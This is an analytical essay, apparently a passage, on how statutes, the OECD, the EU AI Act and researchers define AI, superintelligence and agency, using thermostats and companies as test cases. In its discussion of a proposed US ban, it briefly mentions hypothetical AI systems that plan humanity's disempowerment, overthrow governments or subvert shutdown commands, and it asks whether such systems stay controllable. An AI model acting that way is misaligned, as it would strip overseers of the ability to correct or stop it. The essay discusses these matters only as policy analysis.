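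The statute's opening sentence is nearly word for word the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. OECD members revised that definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024), but US law still uses the older wording.

The revised definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Under the definition, AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and in how much they adapt after deployment.

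The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition includes systems that write text or make images. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, since they receive a system's actions and provide input for it to sense. It also dropped the requirement that objectives be "human-defined" and now allows them to be explicit or implicit, because a developer may never write the objective down. For example, a self-driving car can have rules about traffic but no stated aim of protecting lives, and a language model learns its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers.

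A thermostat's objective is almost entirely human-defined, so on this point it fits the older wording in the US statute better than a language model does. A language-model agent probably still qualifies, because a user gives it a task.

Whether the revised definition excludes the thermostat depends on what "infers" means. According to the OECD, a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes them by passing its input through one or more models. So the thermostat infers if its policy is a model. But the memorandum, which the OECD's *What is AI?* quotes, defines a model partly by its function of making the inferences that turn inputs into outputs. So we can't tell whether the thermostat has a model without knowing whether it makes inferences, and vice versa.

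*What is AI?* also says that people may build a model by hand, and that an objective may be implicit in rules such as "If the traffic light is red, stop". The thermostat's rule, "if T < 19.5, heating on", has the same form. Both points favour including the thermostat. But "infers" is also meant to cover the building of the system, when it derives a model from data or other inputs, and a thermostat derives nothing while somebody is assembling it.

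The OECD's discussion of Deep Blue suggests a better way to decide what counts as AI. Engineers gave the chess computer the rules of the game, which were enough for legal moves but not for good ones. Those came mostly from its own reasoning about how the game might continue. A thermostat, by contrast, has nothing to work out, because its manufacturer has already decided what it should do at every temperature. Excluding thermostats on this basis seems reasonable, but the definition doesn't mention it.

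The company again fails only at "machine-based", two words that the revision left alone.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act closely follows the OECD's definition but moves autonomy into the main sentence, which requires an AI system to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped very similar words because they suggested a single system whose autonomy goes up and down.

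*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the article into seven elements and explains each. The European Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The thermostat gets through most of the elements without difficulty.

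- It is machine-based.
- It has some autonomy, since it switches the boiler without anyone's help. The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. (It also speaks of outputs that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified", which fits the thermostat less well.)
- It doesn't adapt, but the article says only that a system "may" do so. Here the law disagrees with Chollet and Wang, whose definitions give no intelligence to a system that never learns.
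- It has an explicit objective. The Commission separates a system's objective from its intended purpose, which for a thermostat would be 20 °C and a comfortable house respectively.
- It makes decisions, and they influence a physical environment.

The remaining element is that the system infers how to generate its outputs, on which the Commission is much firmer than the OECD. Recital 12 of the Act's preamble excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which closely describes an ordinary thermostat. For the Commission, a system infers only if its developers used an AI technique, which means either machine learning or an approach based on logic and encoded knowledge, and the thermostat's developers used neither.

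But the boundary is less clear than this suggests, because the Commission includes early medical expert systems, whose rules were also written by human experts. The difference seems to be that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions. Suppose a thermostat's program contained three statements: a room that cools quickly while the heating is on probably has an open window; heating a room with an open window wastes fuel; and the heating should stop when it wastes fuel. If the program combined these, it would turn the heating off when the temperature dropped quickly, though nobody had written that instruction. It could fairly be called an AI system, even though people had supplied every statement it used.

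The Commission's examples of systems outside its definition of AI include a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a rule of thumb. Yet Deep Blue, the OECD's example of a reasoning AI system, worked in broadly this way. The Commission's guidelines also list search among the logic-based techniques that do count as AI, which makes the exclusion harder to understand.

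The obstacle to counting a company run by people as an AI system is the term "machine-based", which is again explained loosely. The Commission requires AI systems to be computationally driven, but adds that biological or organic systems qualify "so long as they provide computational capacity". An accounts department is organic and computes. The Commission probably did not have this in mind, since the remark comes straight after one about quantum computers and the rest of the passage is about processors, memory and code. But its explanation covers more than metal and silicon, so "machine-based" may not exclude every organisation.

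### A thermostat that learns

Some thermostats learn when a household gets up and goes to bed, and heat the house to match. Such a thermostat builds a model from what it has sensed and uses it to decide what to do, so it seems to meet clauses (B) and (C) of the US statute. It also meets the OECD's definition, and it adapts in use, much like the OECD's example of a speech recogniser that adjusts to a person's voice.

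Under the EU guidelines the answer depends on how it learns. Three designs show this.

1. The thermostat averages the times at which people turned the heating up last week, and turns it up at that time tomorrow. The Commission excludes a system that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, so this thermostat is presumably not AI either.
2. The thermostat records how long the house takes to warm up. If it took 60 minutes when the temperature outside was 0 °C and 40 minutes when it was 10 °C, a straight line through the two points gives 60 − 2 × (outside temperature). At 4 °C the thermostat starts the boiler 52 minutes early. The Commission counts linear regression, the standard way of fitting such lines, among the well-established methods that don't go beyond "basic data processing", so this one is probably out as well.
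3. The thermostat uses machine learning to find complicated relationships between the weather, the readings of a smart meter and the family's habits. The Commission's own examples of AI include a system that predicts energy consumption in this way, so this thermostat is probably in.

All three learn from data. A reader who had only Article 3(1) would have trouble guessing that the second thermostat doesn't infer anything.

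The Commission's guidelines exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) singles out this exclusion as a strange way to put AI techniques out of scope, and concludes that the guidelines add to the confusion.

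The objection looks right once one applies the exclusion to a thermostat.

Two houses might have the same machine-learning thermostat. In one, the family gets up at seven every day, and a simple average would predict their habits just as well. In the other, a nurse works irregular shifts, and only the more sophisticated method can predict her habits. Taken literally, the exclusion makes the thermostat an AI system in the nurse's house but not in the family's.

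The Commission suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. This raises a similar problem, because as a legal test it would let a system stop being AI once it had been in use long enough. The OECD had noticed that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, as happened with software that reads printed text, although the methods are still textbook AI. It treated this as a fact about how people talk.

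### A company that runs on software

An online shop might use software to set prices, order stock and buy advertising, while a few employees answer complaints and the directors meet four times a year. This company is much more plausibly machine-based than one where people do everything, but none of the three definitions specifies what proportion of decisions software must make for a company to count as a machine.

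The answer depends on what is counted as the system. If the system is the pricing software, the definitions apply to it directly, and it is an AI system if it learned its prices from sales data. If the system is the whole company, the answer depends on whether the remaining employees and directors prevent it from being machine-based. There is little need to settle this under the AI Act, which treats the company as the provider that develops the software or the deployer that uses it, and holds it responsible in that role. Treating the company as the AI system would make it both the product and the business responsible for the product.

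Automation alone wouldn't be enough to meet the EU's definition of AI. A vending machine firm that reorders chocolate whenever a machine has fewer than ten bars left might run almost entirely on machinery. Its software would follow rules that people had written in full, so it would fail the definition for the same reason as the thermostat.

### The regulators' answer

Critics can fairly call the OECD's definition of AI broad and the EU's guidelines vague. The OECD largely accepts that its definition is broad. It sees "no clear red line" between AI and other systems, only a continuum, and says the definition deliberately includes simple systems. Governments can add criteria when they need a narrower definition, for example for decisions about public benefits.

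In response to calls for clarity, the European Commission says that AI systems are too varied to list exhaustively and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. It adds that the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, because its requirements cover only certain uses. Wrongly counting a system as AI therefore does fairly little harm. It could be more harmful to exclude a system by mistake, because the Act's rules on AI systems then don't apply to it, however people use it. This is a reason to worry more about what the definition excludes than about how broad it is.

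The EU left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged when it amended the Act in 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendments took effect. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, changes Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of a "safety component" and adding two definitions of smaller businesses.

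For a learning thermostat, the new rules on safety components may matter more than the definition of AI, because AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product can count as high-risk. The amendments do not treat AI as a safety component if it is used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation, with no bearing on safety, unless its failure would endanger somebody's health. So a thermostat that learns when to warm the bathroom would not normally count as a safety component, but one that controls the heating for frail patients might.

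## Where superintelligence begins

The legal definitions of AI don't depend on how well a machine does its job. A bad translation program is as much an AI system as a good one. A superintelligence has to do better than people, so anyone who defines it has to settle three things:

- breadth, the range of tasks at which it must do better;
- margin, how much better it must do;
- the comparison class, the people it must outperform, who might be median adults, the best experts or a large organised group.

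The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is fairly clear about breadth, but "greatly" leaves the margin vague, and "human" could mean almost any human. Which human we choose can change whether a machine counts as superintelligent. Suppose that three people and a machine take tests in three subjects, each scored out of 100.

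| | Chess | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 99 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| Doctor | 20 | 95 | 30 | 48 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 30 | 95 | 48 |
| Machine | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The machine easily outperforms each person overall, since its average is nearly twice anyone else's. It would still fail a test that required it to outperform the best person in each subject, because each of the three subjects has someone who scores higher. It also loses to the three people working as a team, because they can give each test to the specialist and score 99, 95 and 95.

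Genewein and colleagues think a system that reaches but doesn't exceed expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of what they call artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Margins are also hard to compare across domains, because tasks don't share a unit. Chess has Elo ratings, under which a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, or about 91% for a 400-point lead. Medicine and law have no comparable unit. In noughts and crosses, nobody can beat a person who plays perfectly, so no machine could have any margin over that person. The word "virtually" in "virtually all domains" allows for such exceptions.

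### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine meets this definition only if it surpasses the best person at every intellectual activity by a large margin, and the machine in the table is far from doing so.

Good had a reason for defining an ultraintelligent machine so broadly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so one could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. But this argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a machine that excelled at design would start the explosion just as well even if it were very bad at law.

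Good's argument has more trouble because he compares the machine with individuals, who don't design modern computers on their own. A machine built by a thousand engineers could be far better than any one of them but worse than the thousand together, and then it couldn't yet improve on their work. People may well run many copies of it, but the argument would then depend on comparing a group of machines with a group of people, which Good's definition doesn't do.

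Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. One of his examples is a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. (Four years is about 35,000 hours, and 35,000 / 10,000 = 3.5.)
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Together they vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
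- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A speed superintelligence must first be able to do everything that a human can, so making a thermostat faster does not bring it any closer to being one. For a system that meets this condition, speed is a useful measure because we can state as a number how much faster the system is than a human.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence sets a higher standard than his general definition. To meet it, a new organisation would have to do vastly better than "any current cognitive system", which presumably includes existing organisations.

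Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Bostrom compares humans with other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years wouldn't arrive at a theory of gravity, and neither would a million chimpanzees, so our minds differ from theirs in more than speed or numbers. A similar difference above the human level is much harder to describe. Bostrom doesn't think the three forms would stay separate for long, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

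### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single line with a scale. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, and performance has five levels above "no AI":

1. Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
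2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
4. Virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues define a superintelligence as a general system at level 5, the top of their scale. A narrow system can also reach level 5. Their example is AlphaFold, which is superhuman at the single task of predicting the shapes of proteins. When they wrote the paper, they put chatbots such as ChatGPT at level 1 among general systems, which they call "emerging AGI".

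"Levels of AGI" lists Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, as an example of a general system with no AI. A company in which people do all the thinking would presumably belong in the same category.

The word "skilled" matters in this scheme because the median adult can't translate Spanish into English at all. A program that produced a few correct sentences would beat the median adult and still be worse than nearly everyone who translates for a living. The top levels are also further apart than their percentiles suggest. If a million people translated Spanish professionally, about 10,000 of them would be better than a system at the 99th percentile, while a superhuman system would be better than all of them.

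But a system reaches level 5 even if it is only very slightly better than the best translator, the best chess player and so on. Good's "far" and Bostrom's "greatly" would rule that system out. Level 5 also only requires a system to beat people one at a time.

### Beating twenty thousand experts

Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring an ASI to exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. They describe AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, borrowing the "competent" level from *Levels of AGI*, which two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had also worked on. Their description omits the word "skilled", so it is arguably a lower standard than the one they borrow.

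Their rough threshold is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

For a group of 20,000 the arithmetic is

20,000 experts × 10 years = 200,000 expert-years

and the system has to produce something better in at most one year. One copy that worked as well as an expert would have to run 200,000 times as fast as a person to put in that much work. Alternatively, 200,000 copies could work at human speed, or 20,000 copies at ten times human speed. Genewein and colleagues would accept any of these, because they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They say that they set the bar high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives.

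The comparison limits people to the computers of 2010 because better tools let people do more, which would keep raising the level a machine has to beat. In the extreme case, people could solve any problem by building an ASI and asking it for the answer, and then no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues say that tens of thousands of experts couldn't do that in ten years with 2010 computers.

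The human side may use its best individual or a group of whatever size works best, drawn from the entire human population. This prevents a system from qualifying by beating a group badly suited to the task. At chess, 20,000 experts voting on every move might well play worse than the world champion alone, so the system has to beat the champion.

The tenfold speed can't apply to everything. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished sooner, however clever the person running it is. Nobody could carry out the comparison either, because testing just one of the thousands of tasks would mean hiring 20,000 experts for a decade and denying them everything invented since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call the groups hypothetical and don't claim to offer a test.

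They defend the roughness by saying that they see intelligence as a continuum, along the lines of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. They want to discuss how AI might get from one region of the continuum to another, which only requires the two regions to be far apart. That seems fair for a research report, but a judge deciding whether somebody had broken a law against ASI would need a more precise boundary.

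| | Breadth | Margin | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | all intellectual activities | far better | the cleverest individual |
| Bostrom | virtually all domains of interest | greatly better | humans, without saying which |
| Morris and colleagues | general, meaning a wide range of cognitive tasks | any | every individual |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | reliably better, in about a tenth of the time | tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

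Genewein and colleagues also give an alternative definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system is an ASI if a large group of people working with it would do virtually no better than the system on its own. If I is a score for general intelligence, S the system and H the group of people, the condition is

I(S + H) ≈ I(S)

If the system scores 0.80 alone and 0.85 with people helping, it isn't an ASI, because the people are still contributing something. It is an ASI if its score stays at 0.80 with their help.

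This definition doesn't need to specify a margin or a date for the technology people can use, because they can use the system itself. It still needs to require breadth, because a pocket calculator multiplies just as well alone as with a thousand mathematicians helping. A thermostat doesn't pass even at its own task, because people could help control the temperature by shutting a door that someone left open.

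Superintelligence could also be said to begin when people can no longer add any cognitive work to an AI system. Genewein and colleagues think this would set a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because people might still add something long after AI systems had overtaken large groups of experts. They decided against this definition because it could wrongly suggest that people would then be obsolete. People would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile.

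Another problem is that a machine could meet the condition by being bad at accepting help. If it ignored everything people told it, adding people would make no difference, however stupid the machine was. The definition has to assume that the people can correct or overrule the machine when they know better.

### How broad current systems are

Systems that beat every human at one task have existed for years, but breadth is harder to judge. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it. They divided the cognitive ability of a well-educated adult into ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scored 100% would be AGI.

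*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports total scores of 27% for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, from 2025. It describes the models' profile of abilities as "jagged". They did well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but badly at speed and at storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero.

An overall percentage can therefore mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would start each day knowing nothing about the day before. That would be a serious handicap in most jobs, and a language-model agent with this weakness would have to work from notes.

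The score is also capped at the human level. A program that proves theorems no mathematician can prove gets 10% for mathematics, the same as one that matches a well-educated adult. So the score measures breadth but not how far a system exceeds human ability, and a system could reach 100% without being superhuman at anything.

O'Neill and colleagues say that most experts still regard systems like ChatGPT as "narrow" AI, which they define as performing a single narrow function at human level or better. That definition doesn't seem to fit a program that translates, writes code and answers questions about medicine. The label makes more sense if the only categories are narrow and general, and general AI must perform at human level on almost everything. Morris and colleagues' "emerging AGI" seems a better label for a system that does many things unevenly.

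GPT-5 is also no longer a good guide to what AI can do. Genewein and colleagues list achievements from 2026 that include proving a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and converting half a million lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Some of this is well beyond a well-educated adult. It is evidence that AI exceeds such an adult by a large margin in mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence that it does so across many fields. Genewein and colleagues think current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

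This helps explain the dispute in September 2026 over whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. Two people could agree about everything Astra could do and still give different answers if one required median performance on most cognitive tasks and the other required a well-educated adult's performance in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. A model with excellent reasoning but poor long-term memory could meet the first standard and fail the second.

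### An official meaning without a comparison

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, renamed AI "Super Intelligence" within the US government. For the purposes of the order, section 3(a) defines "Super Intelligence" as the U.S. Code already defines "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text.

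That removes breadth, margin and comparison class. A spam filter that learns from examples is a Super Intelligence under the order. A thermostat is one too if the opening sentence of the statutory definition is enough on its own to make it an AI.

The order's statement of purpose fits a much smaller group of systems. It praises "today's frontier systems", which do more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence", and gives their growing capabilities as the reason for the new name. A spam filter automates only one such aspect, so it falls outside this group.

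*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has called "Super Intelligence" a much more accurate term. The order's definition can't be inaccurate if it is a stipulation, but it is plainly wrong as a description of how people use the word. Giella notes that AI developers differ on the details but typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The definition also does badly on Carnap's criteria of similarity and exactness. It departs from the old concept of superintelligence without being more exact, because the new term covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence" did.

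The practical effects have been modest. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Giella reports that officials have mostly complied, but "AI" and "SI" now appear side by side on some agencies' websites. In one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which is the older sense of the word.

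Section 3(b) of the order could prove more important. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, one that reflects the capabilities praised in the statement of purpose. The adviser must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If the new definition replaced the existing one and only frontier systems met it, laws that rely on the existing wording could stop applying to simpler systems.

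The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. On 6 December Giella still used the statute's definition of "Super Intelligence". The science adviser may have sent the president a proposal that nobody outside the White House has seen, since Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. In any case, only Congress can change the statute.

### A ban on superintelligence

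Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to make superintelligence illegal. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, describe two ways for an AI system to count:

- it shows, or somebody could easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks;
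- it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Good, Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues all require a superintelligence to do better than the people in their comparison class. The bill's summary only requires it to "match" humans, so an AGI at the level of a median human would count as a superintelligence, and nobody could lawfully build one. Whether or not such a ban is a good idea, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what it prohibits.

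The summary also doesn't specify which humans the system has to match. If the standard is the average person, some existing systems may already qualify. O'Neill and colleagues report that AI systems match or exceed the average person at reading comprehension, visual reasoning, image classification, PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. It is unclear whether these amount to "a broad range of domains or tasks", but they certainly aren't "virtually all" of them.

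Sanders and Casar probably don't intend the ban to cover every advanced system. Their summary separately provides for a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules for developing and deploying it safely, and such rules would hardly be needed if the ban already covered all advanced AI. If "human" means the best experts, the ban is much narrower. But people facing up to 20 years in prison shouldn't have to guess which meaning applies, and neither should the agency, which would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

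The words about easy modification raise the question of the system boundary again. A language model that only answers questions might match humans at few jobs. If somebody puts it in a loop with a web browser and other tools, it may match them at many more. If adding those parts counts as an easy modification, the developer might have built a superintelligence without adding any of them.

The provision about disempowering humanity instead identifies systems by how dangerous they are. It requires only as much breadth as disempowerment would take, and it doesn't compare systems with humans. A system that was extraordinarily good at breaking into computers but poor at chess, medicine and law might qualify. This provision is closer to what the sponsors say worries them. In a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar called for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control".

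A system's intelligence doesn't by itself determine whether people can control it. A superintelligence could in principle do what people tell it, and a system well below human level, such as a computer virus, can be very hard to stop once it has spread. Using superintelligence as a proxy for loss of control therefore risks banning some harmless systems and missing some harmful ones.

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems that "surpass human intelligence". On that wording, an AGI that only equalled a median human would be legal, whereas under the sponsors' summary it would be illegal. The statement also includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be outlawed, but under the summary the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

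### A bill that relies on computing power

An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), also defines artificial superintelligence, but much less depends on its definition. The bill, S. 2938, sponsored by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems.

Summaries of this bill disagree about the same point. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a superintelligence as matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, while the bill-tracking site CongressDocket describes it as having "superhuman cognitive performance across domains". Both add that the system can operate on its own for long periods and might be able to modify itself. These conditions narrow the definition considerably. An AGI that equalled a median human at most tasks but needed new instructions every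 hour wouldn't qualify under either summary.

A mistake about where superintelligence begins would do less harm under S. 2938 than under the Sanders and Casar bill, because S. 2938 doesn't use that boundary to decide which developers have duties. According to CongressDocket, its testing programme would help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, but the duties would fall on developers of any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which means one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and other information on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

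A threshold of this kind has the great advantage that a developer can work out which side of it a system is on before training finishes, without having to find 20,000 experts. It has no breadth, margin or comparison class, and a thermostat is clearly below it.

The drawback is that the same number of calculations can produce a more capable system every year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a system to a given standard has been falling about threefold a year, and perhaps faster. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year. The testing requirement would no longer apply to it, even though it could do the same things. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, but that definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

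## How to test whether something is an agent

The amount of computation used to train a system doesn't show whether it is an agent. Step 1 of the argument about organisations requires an agent to act towards a goal, and it is often unclear whether a system has a goal. A stone rolling down a hill reaches the bottom as reliably as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, but people are much more willing to say that the thermostat is trying to do something. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests that might justify treating the two differently.

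### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do.

- From the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and from what the system is made of. This suits a stone on a slope.
- From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what its designer meant it to do. People expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they chose, though few of them know how its circuits work.
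- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the system has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. This is how people usually predict one another.

On this test, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts it better than treating it as a mechanism does.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, explained on the discussion site LessWrong how to apply the stance. You decide to treat the system as rational and work out what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has given it a chance to learn. Then you work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants best if its beliefs are true. Suppose that some people are discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care about AI and not about football will probably remember the discussion better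 than the score. If the predictions fail because the system makes mistakes, you assume a little less rationality and try again.

The stance works well on a strong chess program. Nobody could predict its next move by working through its code with a pencil, but a good player who assumes that the program wants to win can often guess it. The stance adds nothing for the stone, because someone who assumes that the stone wants to reach the bottom still needs physics to work out how fast it will go and where it will bounce.

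The thermostat falls in between. If it wants the room at 20 °C and believes that the room is at 19.4 °C, it should turn the heating on, and it does. But "below 19.5 °C, heating on" gives the same prediction with less effort. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. (Whether it really has beliefs is a further dispute.)

The result also depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without referring to beliefs. To them, people would be as simple as thermostats are to us. jbkjr concludes that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. But how well the intentional stance predicts a system for a given observer is still an objective fact, because the patterns in the system's behaviour are real whether or not anyone needs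 them.

In practice, the stance can also succeed for the wrong reasons. A commenter on jbkjr's post gave the example of a metal ball controlled by a magnet. The ball might seem to seek some things and avoid others, but most people would say that it isn't an agent on its own.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in the same discussion. People who worry about dangerous AI usually worry that a system will do something new once it is deployed. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system well so far, then calling it an agent gives no reason to expect the stance to keep working in new situations. One reply was that we can also require the stance to predict behaviour in new situations. To build a model that does so, we would need further assumptions about how the system works inside, but "agent" could still have Dennett's meaning.

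Suppose a chess program has played 300 games against its owner and tried to win them all. Its programmer has also told it to lose on the owner's birthday, which is the day of the 301st game. "It wants to win" predicts the first 300 games correctly but gets the 301st wrong. "It wants to please her" predicts all 301, so the intentional stance can handle the case, as the reply claims. But nobody could have chosen between the two goals by watching the first 300 games. Shah seems right that the evidence for what a system will do next has to come from elsewhere, such as its code or training.

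### Comparing two descriptions

The test also needs a way to decide which of two descriptions is better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplied one by turning the physical and intentional stances, but not the design stance, into two families of description.

A device description is a rule that maps the system's past inputs and actions directly to its next action. An agent description contains a goal, which is a function that scores what happens, and a model of the environment. It predicts that the system will choose the action that best serves the goal, apart from a certain proportion of mistakes.

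Every description starts with a weight. For each family, one multiplies the weight of each description by the probability that it gave to what the system actually did, and adds up the results. If the total is M_d for devices and M_g for agents, and the two families start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the weights. One is to halve a description's weight for each extra bit of length, as Legg and Hutter did with the complexity of tasks. In a simplified case where each family has only one description worth considering, and both descriptions predict the behaviour equally well, only their lengths matter.

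| | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 8 bits | 14 bits | 2^6 = 64 to 1 for device |
| Maze-solver | 60 bits | 40 bits | 2^20, or about a million to 1 for agent |

The thermostat's device description is shorter than its agent description because it only states the rule about thresholds, while the agent description has to include a goal and what the heating does to the room. The thermostat therefore has a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, of being a device. The maze-solver's agent description, "it takes the shortest route to the exit", is much shorter than its device description, which needs a turn for every junction.

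These lengths are invented, and Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a closer case. They put it on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple. Descriptions of equal length would give even odds, but a difference of only three bits gives odds of 8 to 1, and computers normally use eight bits to store one letter. A small change in the description language could therefore reverse the verdict on the thermostat, while reversing the verdict on the maze-solver would take a change of more than 20 bits.

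Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, along paths they chose themselves. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and 4^24 (nearly 300 trillion) possible rules. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. They scored each family of descriptions on each path by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the family gave to that path. A lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of one unit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

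| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device (92%) |

The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon is more clearly an agent than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon. The odds that it is an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the other triangle. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle following a simple rule about walls was very unlikely to get there, and this outweighed the wandering triangle's mistakes.

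The verdict on following walls is less convincing. Someone might say that the triangle wants to stay close to a wall, but this wasn't one of the four goals, so the agent descriptions could not explain the path properly.

On another path, the triangle changed course from one balloon to another. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single fixed goal. A lower score means a better fit, so the triangle seemed to be a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path dropped to 30.3, and the triangle seemed to be an agent instead.

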